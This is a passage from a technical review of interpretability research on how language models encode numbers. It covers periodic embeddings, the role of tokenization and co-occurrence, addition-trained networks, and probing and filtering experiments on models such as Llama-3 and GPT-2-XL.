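| Eight numbers per segment | interaction across larger groups | 77.2% |
| Window of 2 tokens | all but one neighbour | 40.6% |
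| Window of 4 tokens | all but the nearest context | 47.4% |
| Window of 8 tokens | context beyond a phrase | 51.7% |
| Window of 64 tokens | context beyond a few sentences | 72.0% |
| PPMI | uses word pairs only | 27.1% |
| word2vec | uses nearby words only | 29.3% |

The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 persist in every row, including the two older methods. Only the probe results differ. In the scrambled-number condition, which removes both kinds of link, κ falls to chance, so the last-digit information in these networks depends on context.

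Links between numbers and words seem to matter more than links between numbers. Removing the links with words reduces κ from 85.4% to 28.8%, whereas removing the links between numbers reduces it to 45.0%. Neither kind alone is enough to match ordinary training. We can't use these values to work out how much each source contributes, because κ isn't additive. The probe may succeed when a model has both sources, even if the information in each is weak.

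Isolating numbers also removes more than the links between them. Numbers often appear close together, as in tables and dates, and the segments there contain very little text, so some of the loss may come from the shorter context. With k = 1, the condition breaks links within long numbers too, because the two tokens of a number such as 365214 fall into different segments.

With windows of two tokens, which give each number a single neighbour, κ is already 40.6%. This means the probe identifies the last digit of about 47% of held-out numbers, compared with 10% for guessing. Limiting each segment to one number allows far more surrounding text but raises κ only to 45.0%. Much of the information about the last digit may therefore come from the tokens right next to the number, such as suffixes, percent signs and decimal points. This is a guess, because Fu and colleagues didn't identify which neighbours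 contribute.

It could also explain why word2vec does worse than a transformer with a tiny window. Word2vec usually ignores the order of the surrounding words, so it treats a suffix directly after the number much like any other nearby word. A transformer predicts the next token specifically, and its layers can combine several clues. The co-occurrence theory describes word2vec well, but here word2vec reaches only about a third of the ordinary transformer's κ, so simple pair counts explain at most part of the transformer's embeddings.

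### Readable digits without arithmetic

Some of these conditions also rule out learning from written sums. With one number token per segment, a segment can't contain an addition problem together with its answer, or even two numerals to add. It can still contain spelled-out numbers such as "seven", but these are separate tokens. A window of four tokens is also too short for a complete sum such as 3 + 4 = 7. Under these conditions, the probes still reach a κ of 45.0% and 47.4% for the last digit, and 85.9% for even against odd with one number per segment. A substantial part of the last-digit structure therefore develops without training on arithmetic.

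Some of the rest could still come from arithmetic. As segments grow from one number to eight, κ rises to 77.2%, and a segment of eight numbers can contain a short calculation. It can also contain lists, dates, page ranges and sports scores, which are probably much more common than calculations on most web pages. No condition removes only the calculations, so the experiments don't measure how much calculations contribute.

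### Whether co-occurrence is a confound

Co-occurrence is a confound for the claim that a model has periodic embeddings because it learned to calculate, since it produces peaks and partly readable digits even in a model that has never seen a sum in numerals. It does not undermine the weaker claim that the model represents the last digit, because co-occurrence, unlike token frequency, is a genuine source of that representation.

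Classes from context could also be useful for arithmetic, since later layers can use a distinction in the embeddings whatever its origin. Fu and colleagues give some evidence that this contextual information helps. When they further trained the ordinary transformer and the one trained on scrambled numbers to do addition with six and nine digits, the ordinary transformer learned markedly faster.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the ordinary transformer had learned far more about numbers than their last digits, including their approximate size and how they are used in sentences. The other model had learned from its corpus that numbers are unrelated to the surrounding text, which prepared it poorly for addition. Comparing the ordinary transformer with the Swap Numbers or one-number-per-segment versions would have been more informative.

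A model can also have a structure typical of co-occurrence without using it in the obvious calculation. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, represents the months as a circle but uses decimal waves to add to them. Feucht and colleagues could recover the circle from the hidden states at the month's own position in every layer they examined. At the end of the question, where the model does the addition, they couldn't reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18. The decimal waves may themselves have started as a by-product of the contexts in which numbers appear.

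## Tokenization: what the splitting of numbers puts in and what it forces

A model learns from tokens, which may be only parts of numbers, so the effects of frequency and context depend on the tokenizer. The tokenizer determines which integers have their own embedding and how much information the last token of a long number carries. It can also turn addition into a problem about remainders.

### Which integers have their own token

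Most tokenizers get their number tokens through byte pair encoding, as Singh and Strouse (2024) describe in *Tokenization counts*. This method starts with single characters. It counts neighbouring pairs in a sample of text, turns the most common pair into a new token, and repeats both steps until the vocabulary reaches a set size. A number gets its own token only if its digits occur together often enough.

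GPT-2's tokenizer, which GPT-3 also used, works this way. According to *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023), the tokenizer has a token for every integer up to about 520 and for 916 of the first 10,000, including every year from 1930 to 2020. Fu and colleagues count 819 integers below 1,000 that have a token. The integers 0 to 520 account for 521 of these, so only 298 of the 479 from 521 to 999 have one. Singh and Strouse found no clear pattern in which integers lack a token, except that nearly all multiples of ten have one. For example, 710 can have a token when 711 doesn't.

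GPT-2's number tokens are therefore a sample selected by frequency, and the selection has a period of ten. We can represent the selection as a list with a 1 for each integer that has a token and a 0 for each that doesn't. If every multiple of ten has a token and the gaps above 520 are otherwise random, the list's spectrum has a peak at every harmonic of ten, each about five times as high as the background that the random gaps produce. An analyst who filled the gaps in GPT-2's table with zeros would add this pattern to the embeddings' spectrum. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by using only the integers up to 520.

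The gaps matter much less for probes. Under the same assumption, 100 of the 819 number tokens end in 0, so a probe that always predicted 0 would be right 12.2% of the time instead of 10%. That is a κ of about 2.5%, compared with 99.9% for the last digit in GPT-2.

Spaces complicate comparisons between models. Many vocabularies contain the same word twice, with and without a leading space. Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, note that the two entries have different representations. GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary, but Kantamneni and Tegmark give its range of single-token integers as 0 to 361 because they count the form with a space. Results for GPT-2 and GPT-J can therefore concern different tokens for the same integer.

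| Way of splitting | Model | Integers below 1,000 with their own token |
|---|---|---|
| Merges by frequency | GPT-2, GPT-3 | 819, including all from 0 to 520 |
| Merges by frequency | GPT-J | all from 0 to 361, with a space in front |
| Merges by frequency | Pythia-6.9B | all from 0 to 557 |
| Merges by frequency | Mamba-2.8B | 877 |
| Blocks of up to three digits | GPT-4, Llama-3 | 1,000 |
| Single digits | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral | 10 |

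The last two methods are still in use. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists Qwen among the models with single-digit tokens, and newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open models among those with a token for every string of one to three digits.

Even when a tokenizer has a token for every number in a range, the token indices can reflect how common each number is. The GPT-4o tokenizer has a token for every number below 1,000 and none above, according to *a new class of glitch tokens*, but their indices don't follow numerical order. The token for 740 has index 37,779, while those for 741 and 742 have indices 47,572 and 48,725. Common strings are merged earlier and get lower indices, so the round number 740 probably has the lowest index of the three because it is the most common. This order can't produce a peak by itself,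 since the index is only a label.

With single-digit tokens, the original finding can't arise because the embedding table has only ten rows for numbers, enough for only one cycle of period ten. Researchers who study such models have to use hidden states, where the model has already combined several tokens.

### Token counts and number counts

Longer numbers consist of several tokens, and older tokenizers split them irregularly. GPT-2's tokenizer splits 2249 into 2 and 249, 2250 into 22 and 50, and 2251 into 225 and 1. According to *bpe blues +*, GPT's older tokenizer encodes 2.0% of all four-digit numbers as one token, 95.7% as two and 2.4% as three.

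*Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024) explains that the tokenizers of GPT-4 and Llama-3 consistently split numbers into blocks of three digits from the left, so 21645 becomes 216 and 45. The year 2024 becomes 202 and 4. In a corpus tokenized this way, the count for the token 202 therefore includes every year from 2020 to 2029, and the count for 4 includes 1994 and 2014.

This affects the token counts in which Fu and colleagues found peaks without using any model. Years probably contribute little to those peaks, because they raise the counts of a few neighbouring tokens, such as 199, 200, 201 and 202, which adds power at many frequencies but doesn't favour a period of ten.

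Long round numbers are more likely to matter. Without a comma, 15000 is split into 150 and 00, and 45000 into 450 and 00. When a writer rounds a number with at least four digits to two significant digits, its first token ends in 0. People's preference for round numbers in the tens of thousands therefore also raises the counts of the tokens 150 and 450.

Commas change how a number is split. The number 12,500 becomes 12, a comma and 500, which adds to the count of 500, another round token. But 12,000 ends in the token 000, which isn't in the list from 0 to 999 because integers aren't usually written that way. Similarly, 080 is a different token from 80.

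The peaks in the token counts therefore combine several kinds of roundness. Counting complete numbers before tokenization would separate them. The result from the scrambled corpus still holds because it concerns token frequency, which isn't quite the same as how often people write each number. The scrambling also broke up long numbers, because each of their tokens was drawn separately at random.

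### What the last token reveals

A written integer ends in its units digit, so its last token does too. In 216456, the token 456 is enough to show that the number is even, ends in 6, and leaves a remainder of 456 when divided by 1,000. Since layers only add to the hidden state, the hidden state at that position usually still contains the token's identity. A linear probe there may therefore recover these properties without any information from the rest of the number.

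Fu and colleagues trained probes on numbers up to 999,999 in seven pretrained models, using the hidden state of the last token in a middle layer. They describe this as a harder test than probing single-token numbers because the last token alone doesn't determine the number, so the model has to bring in information from earlier tokens. But most of the remainders they tested can be computed without knowing the whole number.

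If Fu and colleagues drew their numbers evenly, which they don't specify, a probe of Llama-3 that used only the last token would give the correct remainder after division by 1,000 about 91% of the time. Under that assumption, 90% of the numbers have six digits and end in a three-digit token, which fixes the remainder. Another 9% have five digits and end in a two-digit token, which leaves ten possibilities. For division by 100, the last token fails to fix the remainder only for four-digit numbers, which are fewer than 1% of the total.

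The first row of this table gives the estimate, and the others give the measured κ. All values are percentages.

| | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token only, blocks of three from the left | 100 | 99.2 | 91.0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98.1 | 96.3 | 88.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.1 | 98.4 | 92.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.1 | 98.5 | 92.1 | −0.5 |
| GPT-2 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.1 | −1.2 |
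| GPT-2 XL | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 | −1.8 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 2.7 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 | −0.4 |

The Llama results are close to the estimate for every divisor, including the drop at 1,000. At 1,000, the two larger Llama models score about one point above the estimate, which could be due to sampling error or a little information from the preceding token. The Llama results therefore provide almost no evidence that these models combine information across tokens, though this inference depends on how the numbers were drawn.

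GPT-2 is different because its vocabulary has gaps. If it has no token for 711, a number ending in 711 has to end in a shorter token. At least 181 of the 1,000 possible three-digit endings lack their own token. There are only 110 shorter tokens, the ten single digits and the hundred pairs from 00 to 99, and the best guess for each can be right for only one ending. Knowing the last token would therefore identify at most 819 + 110 = 929 of the 1,000 endings, or 92.9%. The few four-digit tokens could add about one percentage point.

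GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL reach 98.1% and 99.0%, so if the numbers were drawn evenly, their hidden states must contain some information from earlier tokens, though possibly only the hundreds digit. For Mamba-2.8B, which has 877 number tokens, the same limit is 98.7%. Its measured value is also 98.7%, so the result doesn't show whether the model uses earlier tokens.

Division by 7 is the only case in the table that needs the whole number. Since 1,001 is a multiple of 7, a six-digit number with blocks q and r has the same remainder as r − q. For 365214, this is 214 − 365 = −151, which gives a remainder of 3. If the first block is unknown, all seven remainders are about equally likely.

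The probes perform at chance for 7 in every model, as they would if they could use only the last token. But this doesn't prove that the hidden state lacks the first block, since a linear probe can't combine separately stored blocks.

Division by 10,000 would be a better test for Llama-3, since it requires one digit from the preceding token but no complicated combination. Fu and colleagues state that these remainders are also separable, but their table has no value for them.

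### Breaks where the number of digits changes

The number of digits in a number also affects how models represent it. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) measured distances between hidden states in six models, using the numbers from 4 to 20 and a set of numbers between 70 and 130. One formula predicted the distance between two numbers from the difference between their logarithms, and a second added a fixed amount if the numbers had different digit counts.

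The formula with the added amount fitted better in all six models and in every layer of the main analysis. Including the amount raised the correlation by 0.023 to 0.087 at the boundary between 9 and 10, and by 0.162 to 0.476 at the boundary between 99 and 100. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the correlation by 0.319 at 100 but only 0.017 at 150, where the digit count doesn't change.

Four of the models use tokenizers that add a token at 10 and another at 100, which could explain their breaks. Llama-3 uses one token for each of these numbers, so its break needs another explanation. Cacioli concludes that a change in the number of characters is enough to produce the break, and that an increase in token count amplifies it but isn't necessary.

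The amplification isn't evident at 100, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct shows a larger gain than Mistral, Gemma and Qwen, which all need an extra token there. The number of characters also can't affect Llama-3 directly, because it receives only the token's index, so it must have learned the difference from how the tokens occur in text.

Llama-3's tokenizer creates one such difference. It splits numbers into blocks of three digits from the left, so only a three-digit token can be directly followed by another number token. After 100, the next token may be another block of the same number, but after 99 it can't be. A model that distinguishes the two cases will predict the next token better. This is an inference, but it would explain why Llama-3's break is so much larger at 100 than at 10, where the rule makes no difference.

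A single step at 100 adds power mainly at long periods, so these breaks don't help explain the peaks at 2, 5 and 10. But they show that the geometry of number representations can reflect both a number's value and how people write it.

### How splitting creates remainders

Splitting has a different effect when a model learns to add. Take 365,214 + 128,900 = 494,114, with each number in two blocks of three digits. The last blocks add up to 214 + 900 = 1,114, so the last block of the answer is 114 with a carry of 1. The first block is 365 + 128 + 1 = 494. In general, if a_i, b_i and c_i are the blocks at position i, counted from the right, then

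c_i = (a_i + b_i + γ_i) mod 1,000,

where γ_i is the carry from the block to the right and is either 0 or 1. The last block has no carry, so γ₀ = 0. Every block of the answer is therefore a remainder after division by 1,000, although nobody has asked the model for a remainder.

This doesn't happen if each number is a single token and the answer is at most 999. The sum never reaches 1,000, so the same written problems are equally correct as addition modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111, as Fu and colleagues note.

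The formula assumes that the tokenizer forms the blocks from the right, but Llama-3's forms them from the left unless commas separate them. Singh and Strouse use the example 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. Splitting from the left turns the numbers into 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6, and the answer into 118, 315, 36. The last token of the answer is still a remainder, since 80 + 56 = 136 leaves 36 when divided by 100. But the 80 and the 56 are each spread over two tokens, so the model can't calculate 36 from the last token of each number alone.

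Singh and Strouse tested how much this misalignment matters in the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using numbers with seven to nine digits. Commas in the usual places lined the blocks up from the right and raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as a dollar sign or a hash, worked about as well. Separators that kept the blocks lined up from the left didn't help, so the alignment seems to matter more than the familiarity of commas or the extra tokens.

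Almost all of GPT-3.5's loss in accuracy came from problems in which the answer had more digits than either addend, where its accuracy with blocks from the left was 8.25%. On the remaining problems, accuracy didn't fall as the number of carries increased. These experiments didn't examine embeddings, but they show that the tokenizer's blocks strongly influence how well a model adds.

Carries are a further difficulty because the model writes the leftmost block first, before the blocks that determine the carry. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, Van Genabith and Ostermann found that models anticipate carries by looking only one digit ahead. That is enough for 214 + 900, where the leading digits 2 and 9 already produce a carry, but not for 456 + 543, where 4 + 5 = 9 and the carry depends on the digits that follow.

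Larger blocks reduce the number of steps but make each step harder to learn. Adding two nine-digit numbers takes nine or ten steps with single digits and three or four with blocks of three. But the model then has to learn a million pairs of blocks instead of 100 pairs of digits. *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* suggests that this may be a good trade for transformers, because they memorize well and have trouble with long sequences of steps.

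### Networks trained only on addition

To test whether these remainders produce periodic embeddings, Fu and colleagues trained transformers on addition alone. The randomly initialized networks had about 300 million parameters and learned to predict only the answer after the equals sign. Each run used 3 billion tokens and either the Muon or AdamW optimizer, with two random seeds for each optimizer.

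In one task, the numbers had one to nine digits, so most needed several tokens. Both optimizers produced sharp peaks at the harmonics of ten and a near-perfect κ for 2, 5 and 10. Accuracy on new problems rose smoothly to almost 100%.

The other task used every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 whose sum was at most 999, so each addend and each answer was one token. The networks went through these 500,500 pairs about a thousand times. The spectra differed between optimizers and seeds. With Muon, the peaks were at frequencies unrelated to the decimal periods, and κ remained near chance.

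Under AdamW, one seed led to grokking, in which a network that has memorized its training problems suddenly starts to solve new ones. Fu and colleagues report that this happened between 1.6 and 2 billion tokens. With the other seed, the network never generalized and didn't reach 100% accuracy on its training problems. In the published results, κ is near chance for all divisors in the single-token task, which seems to include the run that generalized. A network can therefore learn to add even if the last digit can't be read linearly from its embeddings.

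A circular probe showed the same contrast. It placed 84% of held-out numbers nearest to the correct digit on the circle for the nine-digit network, compared with 11% for the three-digit network. As with Levy and Geva's probes, this is better evidence that the network encodes the last digit than that it arranges the digits in a circle.

The nine-digit result can't come from human text. A preference for round numbers is also an unlikely cause, because if the addends were drawn evenly within each length, each last digit would be about equally common among the tokens from 100 to 999. Arithmetic is therefore a separate source of peaks, and unlike frequency, it also makes the digits readable.

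The single-token result is consistent with the model that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch on single-token numbers. That model had no peaks at short periods but still solved most new problems, which contradicts the claim in *Integer tokenization is insane* that models have to memorize sums such as 54 + 72 when every number has its own token.

### Whether the remainders are the cause

Fu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to the remainders. With tied embeddings, training the model to predict blocks modulo 1,000 directly affects the embedding table. They argue that this raises Φ₁₀₀₀ and therefore Φ_T for every T that divides 1,000, including 2, 5 and 10.

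The last step doesn't follow. With 1,000 numbers and T = 1,000, each number is alone in its residue class, so Φ₁₀₀₀ is the total power at all frequencies except 0. It is large for any thousand distinct embeddings, including random ones, and it can be large without a peak at any particular period.

A more plausible explanation is that the last digit is an easy part of the problem. The last digit of 214 + 900 depends only on 4 and 0, so a network can learn this part from 100 combinations of digits instead of a million pairs of blocks. The last digit also narrows the possible answers from 1,000 to 100. But the same shortcut exists in three-digit addition, where the networks didn't develop readable digits, so the shortcut alone can't explain the difference between the two tasks.

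The tasks also differ in the number of distinct problems. Nine-digit addition has so many possible pairs that a network rarely sees the same problem twice, so memorizing answers doesn't help. In the three-digit task, each pair came up about a thousand times, so memorizing could work. This repetition, rather than the absence of remainders, could explain the missing structure.

Fu and colleagues removed that difference in a further experiment, training networks on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. One tokenizer split numbers into blocks of up to three digits, and the other gave most numbers a single token. The network with three-digit blocks developed the usual peaks and readable digits, while the other developed neither.

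This is better evidence for the effect of tokenization, but it also changes how often each number token occurs. A tokenizer with one token for each number up to 999,999 needs about a million number tokens instead of about a thousand. With the same amount of training, each token occurs roughly a thousand times less often, so its embedding gets far fewer updates to move it away from its random starting value. The lack of structure would be unsurprising if the network with single tokens also failed to learn addition.

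The experiments establish that splitting numbers leads to decimal structure in networks trained on addition, but they don't isolate remainders as the reason. A further test could keep the three-digit task and its tokens, include all pairs of addends, and train one network to give the ordinary sum and another to give only its last three digits. Both would be trained on the same addends equally often, but only the second would have to wrap around at 1,000. Earlier results from networks trained on addition modulo 113 suggest that wrapping around would produce waves, though not necessarily with decimal periods.

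### Addition in other bases

If the periods come from the way numbers are written, they should change with the base. Fu and colleagues trained networks on addition with up to six digits in bases 10, 15 and 16. The probes were perfect for periods 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and for periods 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the peaks were at arbitrary frequencies and the probes performed at chance.

Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If two numbers p and q share no factor other than 1, the remainder after division by pq is equivalent to the pair of remainders after division by p and by q. For example, 7 is the only digit that is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Addition modulo 10 therefore splits into independent problems modulo 2 and modulo 5, and addition modulo 15 splits into problems modulo 3 and modulo 5. Addition modulo 16 doesn't split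 this way because 16 is a power of 2.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't fully explain the results. In base 16, as in base 10, whether a sum is even depends only on whether the addends are even, and a network could learn this as an easy first part of the problem. The theorem doesn't rule this out. It shows only that base 16 has no second, independent part that would combine with evenness to give the full answer.

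Networks can also develop waves on a task that doesn't split into independent parts. Addition modulo the prime 113 is such a task, and the small networks trained on it developed waves whose frequencies varied with the seed, much like the arbitrary frequencies in base 16. The base-16 network may have found a similar solution, with waves that don't make the remainders modulo 2 or 16 linearly readable. Or it may have failed to learn addition, in which case its frequencies would mean very little.

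The theorem also predicts somewhat different periods if the network works with three-digit blocks. The relevant number in base 10 is then 1,000, which splits into 8 and 125, instead of 10, which splits into 2 and 5. The periods that appeared are those of the last digit, so the network seems to treat the last digit as a separate unit, which the theorem does not explain.

More bases would provide a better test, since only three have been tried and the one failure could have some other cause. The theorem-based explanation predicts no structure in bases 7, 8 and 9, and readable remainders on division by 3, 4 and 12 in base 12.

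The results for bases 10 and 15 show that the periods follow the written form of numbers, but this could happen even if arithmetic weren't the source. If people wrote in base 15, their round numbers would be multiples of 15, and their prices and lists would probably have patterns of the same length.

### Splitting in ordinary language training

Much of this may have little effect on models trained on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues found that probes in their language experiments did best for 2, 5 and 10 and were near chance for 3, 7 and 9. They attribute this pattern to the tokenizer, but their evidence comes from the addition experiments. All the networks they trained on ordinary text used the Llama-3 tokenizer, so they didn't test the claim on language.

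Evidence from pretrained models suggests that the tokenizer isn't decisive. GPT-2 splits long numbers irregularly, which should make the simple rule for blocks much less useful, but the last digits of numbers are as readable from its representations as from Llama-3's. The peaks also appear in GloVe, an older method that learns one vector for each whole word and never predicts the blocks of a sum. FastText, another older method, also has the peaks, but it is a weaker example because it normally builds a word's vector partly from pieces of its spelling, so numbers with the same ending can share part of their vectors.

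Ordinary text contains few long sums compared with dates, prices and page numbers. The networks limited to one number token at a time were trained without any long sums and still developed partly readable digits. Learning to add in blocks could strengthen this structure in models that train on a lot of worked arithmetic. Measuring the tokenizer's own contribution would require training the same network on the same text with different tokenizers.

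## Whether models compute with the periodic component

A probe can show what a model's vectors contain, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the vectors while the model works on a problem and see how its answer changes. Several groups have done this with periodic number representations, and their results make a good case that models use the last digit when they add. The case that models add by rotating circles is weaker, because a model that looked up pairs of last digits in a table would pass most of the same tests.

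Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found a clear example of a model failing to use information that probes can read. They gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and trained probes on the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model writes its answer. They chose 800 problems so that the model got the first digit of the answer wrong in about half of them. In the last few layers, the probes still recovered the correct first digit more than 90% of the time. The probes don't seem to have done the addition themselves, because at layer 5 similar probes could already read the digits of both addends but not the answer. Sun and colleagues think the hidden states contain partial, noisy information about the correct result, which the model doesn't fully turn into output.

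### Lookup and rotation

In 15 + 93 = 108, the last digit of the answer depends only on 5 and 3. A network could store the result for each of the hundred pairs of last digits, for example with neurons that respond to particular pairs, and look up 8. Or it could place 5 and 3 at angles of 5/10 and 3/10 of a turn and add the angles to get 8/10.

Both methods leave the same periodic traces in the output. If the table is correct, the score it gives a candidate digit depends on the addends' last digits r and s only through their sum. We can write this score as g(r + s), where g repeats every ten integers, and g is then a sum of waves:

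g(r + s) = Σ_k G(k) · exp(2πikr/10) · exp(2πiks/10)

with k running from 0 to 9. Every term is the product of a wave in r and a wave in s with the same frequency, which is exactly what a rotation computes. Output scores that have a period of ten in a + b therefore show that a model gets the last digit right, but not how. To tell a table from a rotation, we need evidence about the steps in between.

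### Recovering digits with a circular probe

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva began with the mistakes that models make. They gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000, to Llama 3 8B, and most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. They also asked the model which of two numbers was larger when the two differed in only one digit. It was wrong for 6% of the pairs when that was the units digit, 3% when it was the tens digit and 8% when it was the hundreds digit. A model that compared sizes should confuse 121 and 821 less often than 121 and 128.

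These mistakes suggest that the model handles digits separately. To see whether it also stores them separately, Levy and Geva trained a circular probe for each digit position on the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for the numbers up to 2,000, with 1,800 numbers for training and 200 for testing. A prediction counted as correct only if every digit was right. Averaged over the layers from the third upwards, accuracy was 0.91 for Llama and 0.92 for Mistral. It was at most about 0.2 in most other bases, and somewhat higher in base 5. A probe that treated the whole number as one position on a circle of 2,000 steps was right less than 1% of the time.

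The comparison puts small bases at a disadvantage because they need more digits. The number 1,365 has eleven digits in base 2. If a probe got each digit right 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would recover the whole number only 17% of the time. Bases 9 and 11 are fairer comparisons because, like base 10, they need up to four digits in this range, and base 10 clearly outperformed them too.

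The units digit is easy to recover because it is always part of the last token, where the probe reads the hidden state. The other digits are a better test because the last token contains only the units digit for half of the numbers. For example, Llama's tokenizer splits 1,365 into 136 and 5. The probe can reach an accuracy of 0.91 only if the model has brought in digits from the preceding token. This fits the low accuracy that Levy and Geva found before the third layer.

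They also applied Llama's probes, without further training, to the number words from "zero" to "fifty". At layer 14, the best layer, the probes identified 35 of the 51 words correctly (68.6%). The model therefore seems to represent numerals and number words in partly the same way, which makes it less likely that the probes respond only to the identity of digit tokens. However, choosing the best layer afterwards makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is.

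### A circle of digits or ten clusters

High accuracy from a circular probe doesn't show that the digits form a circle, because it could also come from ten unrelated clusters. Let M be the matrix whose ten columns are the average hidden states for the ten digits, and let C be a matrix with two rows that gives the ten target points in the plane. If the ten averages are linearly independent, as those of unrelated clusters almost certainly would be, there is a matrix M⁺ for which M⁺M is the identity. The probe P = CM⁺ then satisfies

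PM = C

and puts every average exactly on its target.

However, fitting ten clusters into a plane brings them closer together. Suppose the clusters lie along perpendicular axes at equal distances from the origin, with equal noise in every direction. Relative to the noise, the margin between neighbouring digits is then about five times larger for an ordinary ten-class probe than for a circular one. If the digits form a circle in one plane, both probes have the same margin. With noisy hidden states, the ordinary probe should therefore be more accurate than the circular one if the digits are clusters, and equally accurate if they form a circle.

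Sun and colleagues made this comparison for the first digit of the answer. On plain sums, their circular probe, their ten-class logistic probe and a small neural network all levelled off at about 92%, which they interpret as support for a circular code. When they embedded the sums in word problems that the model solved step by step, the logistic probe and the network again reached about 92% but the circular probe only about 85%, so some of the information about the digit must lie outside the circle.

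Their tie also concerns the first digit, which follows the size of the number. The sums ran from 200 to 999, so this digit went only from 2 to 9, and the probe never had to place a 9 next to a 0. A slightly bent line of numbers in order of size would give much the same result. Levy and Geva found two such bends among the numbers 0 to 999 at layer 2 of Llama, where the two directions of greatest variation show one half circle for the numbers up to 99 and another for all the numbers together. They also averaged the hidden states of all numbers with the same tens digit and found a circular pattern along the two main directions. This is better evidence for a circle than the probes provide, since nobody trained these directions to put the digits in order, but it does not cover the last digit.

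Two simple tests could settle whether models represent the last digit as a circle or as unrelated clusters. The first is to train the circular probe with the digits in scrambled order, which should work about as well for unrelated clusters but fail for a circle. The second is to train it on nine digits and see where the tenth lands. The tenth should land in its own gap if the digits form a circle, and near the centre if they are unrelated clusters. Neither Levy and Geva nor Kantamneni and Tegmark report these tests for the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark did something similar with a circle of period 100. They fitted it to the numbers that don't end in 3, and the numbers 3, 13, 23 and so on then landed roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. This shows that numbers of similar size have similar representations, but it gives very little evidence about last digits, because the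 wave takes a hundred steps to repeat.

### Flipping a digit inside the model

Levy and Geva also changed Llama's hidden states on problems of the form "x + 0 =", with x from 0 to 999. At layer 3, they took the part of the hidden state along a digit probe's two directions, reversed it, and multiplied it by 19. Reversing a position on a circle of ten digits adds five, modulo 10, so doing this for the tens digit of 375 should make the model answer 325. They chose 19 by searching for the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number.

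The model gave exactly the intended answer in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. In the same order, its answer was close to the intended one in 47%, 50% and 50% of cases. Levy and Geva count an answer as close if it is off by less than a change of one in the changed digit. For the units digit, only exact answers would meet this definition, so the 50% presumably includes errors of one.

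They compare these rates with 0.1%, the chance of picking the right answer at random from a thousand numbers. A more demanding baseline is an intervention that replaces the chosen digit with a random one and leaves the other two alone. It would give the intended answer 10% of the time, and the exact results are hardly better. For the units digit, it would come within one of the intended answer 28% of the time, so the 50% result is more convincing.

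The model often landed on a digit next to the intended one, but these near misses don't distinguish a circle from unrelated clusters, because both would produce them. The probe itself arranges the clusters in order, so a push across its plane strengthens the opposite digit most and that digit's two neighbours 81% as much.

The experiment shows that the directions the probe found affect the number Llama writes. It is weaker evidence about addition, since a model can answer "x + 0 =" by copying x. Levy and Geva conclude that the digit representation has a causal role, but they acknowledge that the model may have other representations of the number or may pass some information on before layer 3.

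### Filtering waves out of GPT-2-XL

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add two numbers, each up to 260, with prompts such as "Put together 15 and 93", until it solved 99.74% of new problems. They then multiplied the output of each attention layer and each MLP by the model's output embedding matrix, which gave a score for every integer from 0 to 520, and broke these scores down into waves of different periods. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers, and the attention layer in layer 40 had its strongest waves at periods 5 and 10.

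The filter replaces a layer's output with the nearest vector whose scores contain none of the chosen waves. A period of 10.4 separates the waves into two groups. This table gives the model's accuracy with every layer filtered.

| Filtered outputs | Periods above 10.4 removed | Periods of 10.4 and below removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLP only | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

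Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer and that attention mainly does modular addition, which determines the last digit.

The drop to 27.08% shows that the model needs short waves, but almost any method of picking one exact answer would need them. Suppose a model had memorized that the answer is 108 and gave this number a score of 1 and every other number 0. About four fifths of the variation in these scores would be at periods of 10.4 and below. Without these waves, the sharp peak at 108 becomes a broad hump that also covers 107 and 109. The filter removes up to 421 directions from hidden states with 1,600 entries, and only nine of these directions are patterns in the last digit. The paper has no control that removes the same number of random directions. The MLP results partly make up for this, because the same filter barely affects accuracy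 there.

The errors after filtering are more informative than the accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues removed the long waves from the MLPs, the wrong answers differed from the right ones by multiples of ten, such as 10, 50 or 100. When they removed the short waves from attention, the errors were all smaller than 6. A model that retrieved whole answers from memory wouldn't make these errors, because the memorized answer would still have the highest score without its long waves. The errors are good evidence that the model computes the last digit and the approximate size at least partly separately.

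The filtering experiments don't show that the model works out the last digit with waves. The filter removes all the harmonics of ten at once, so a model would lose the last digit whether it looked it up in a table or computed it by rotating circles. Zhou and colleagues also kept only the wave of period 2 in the layers' outputs, and the model still got the parity of the answer right 99.59% of the time. But a wave of period 2 has only two values at the integers, so this result is consistent with either a rotation or a rule such as "odd plus odd is even".

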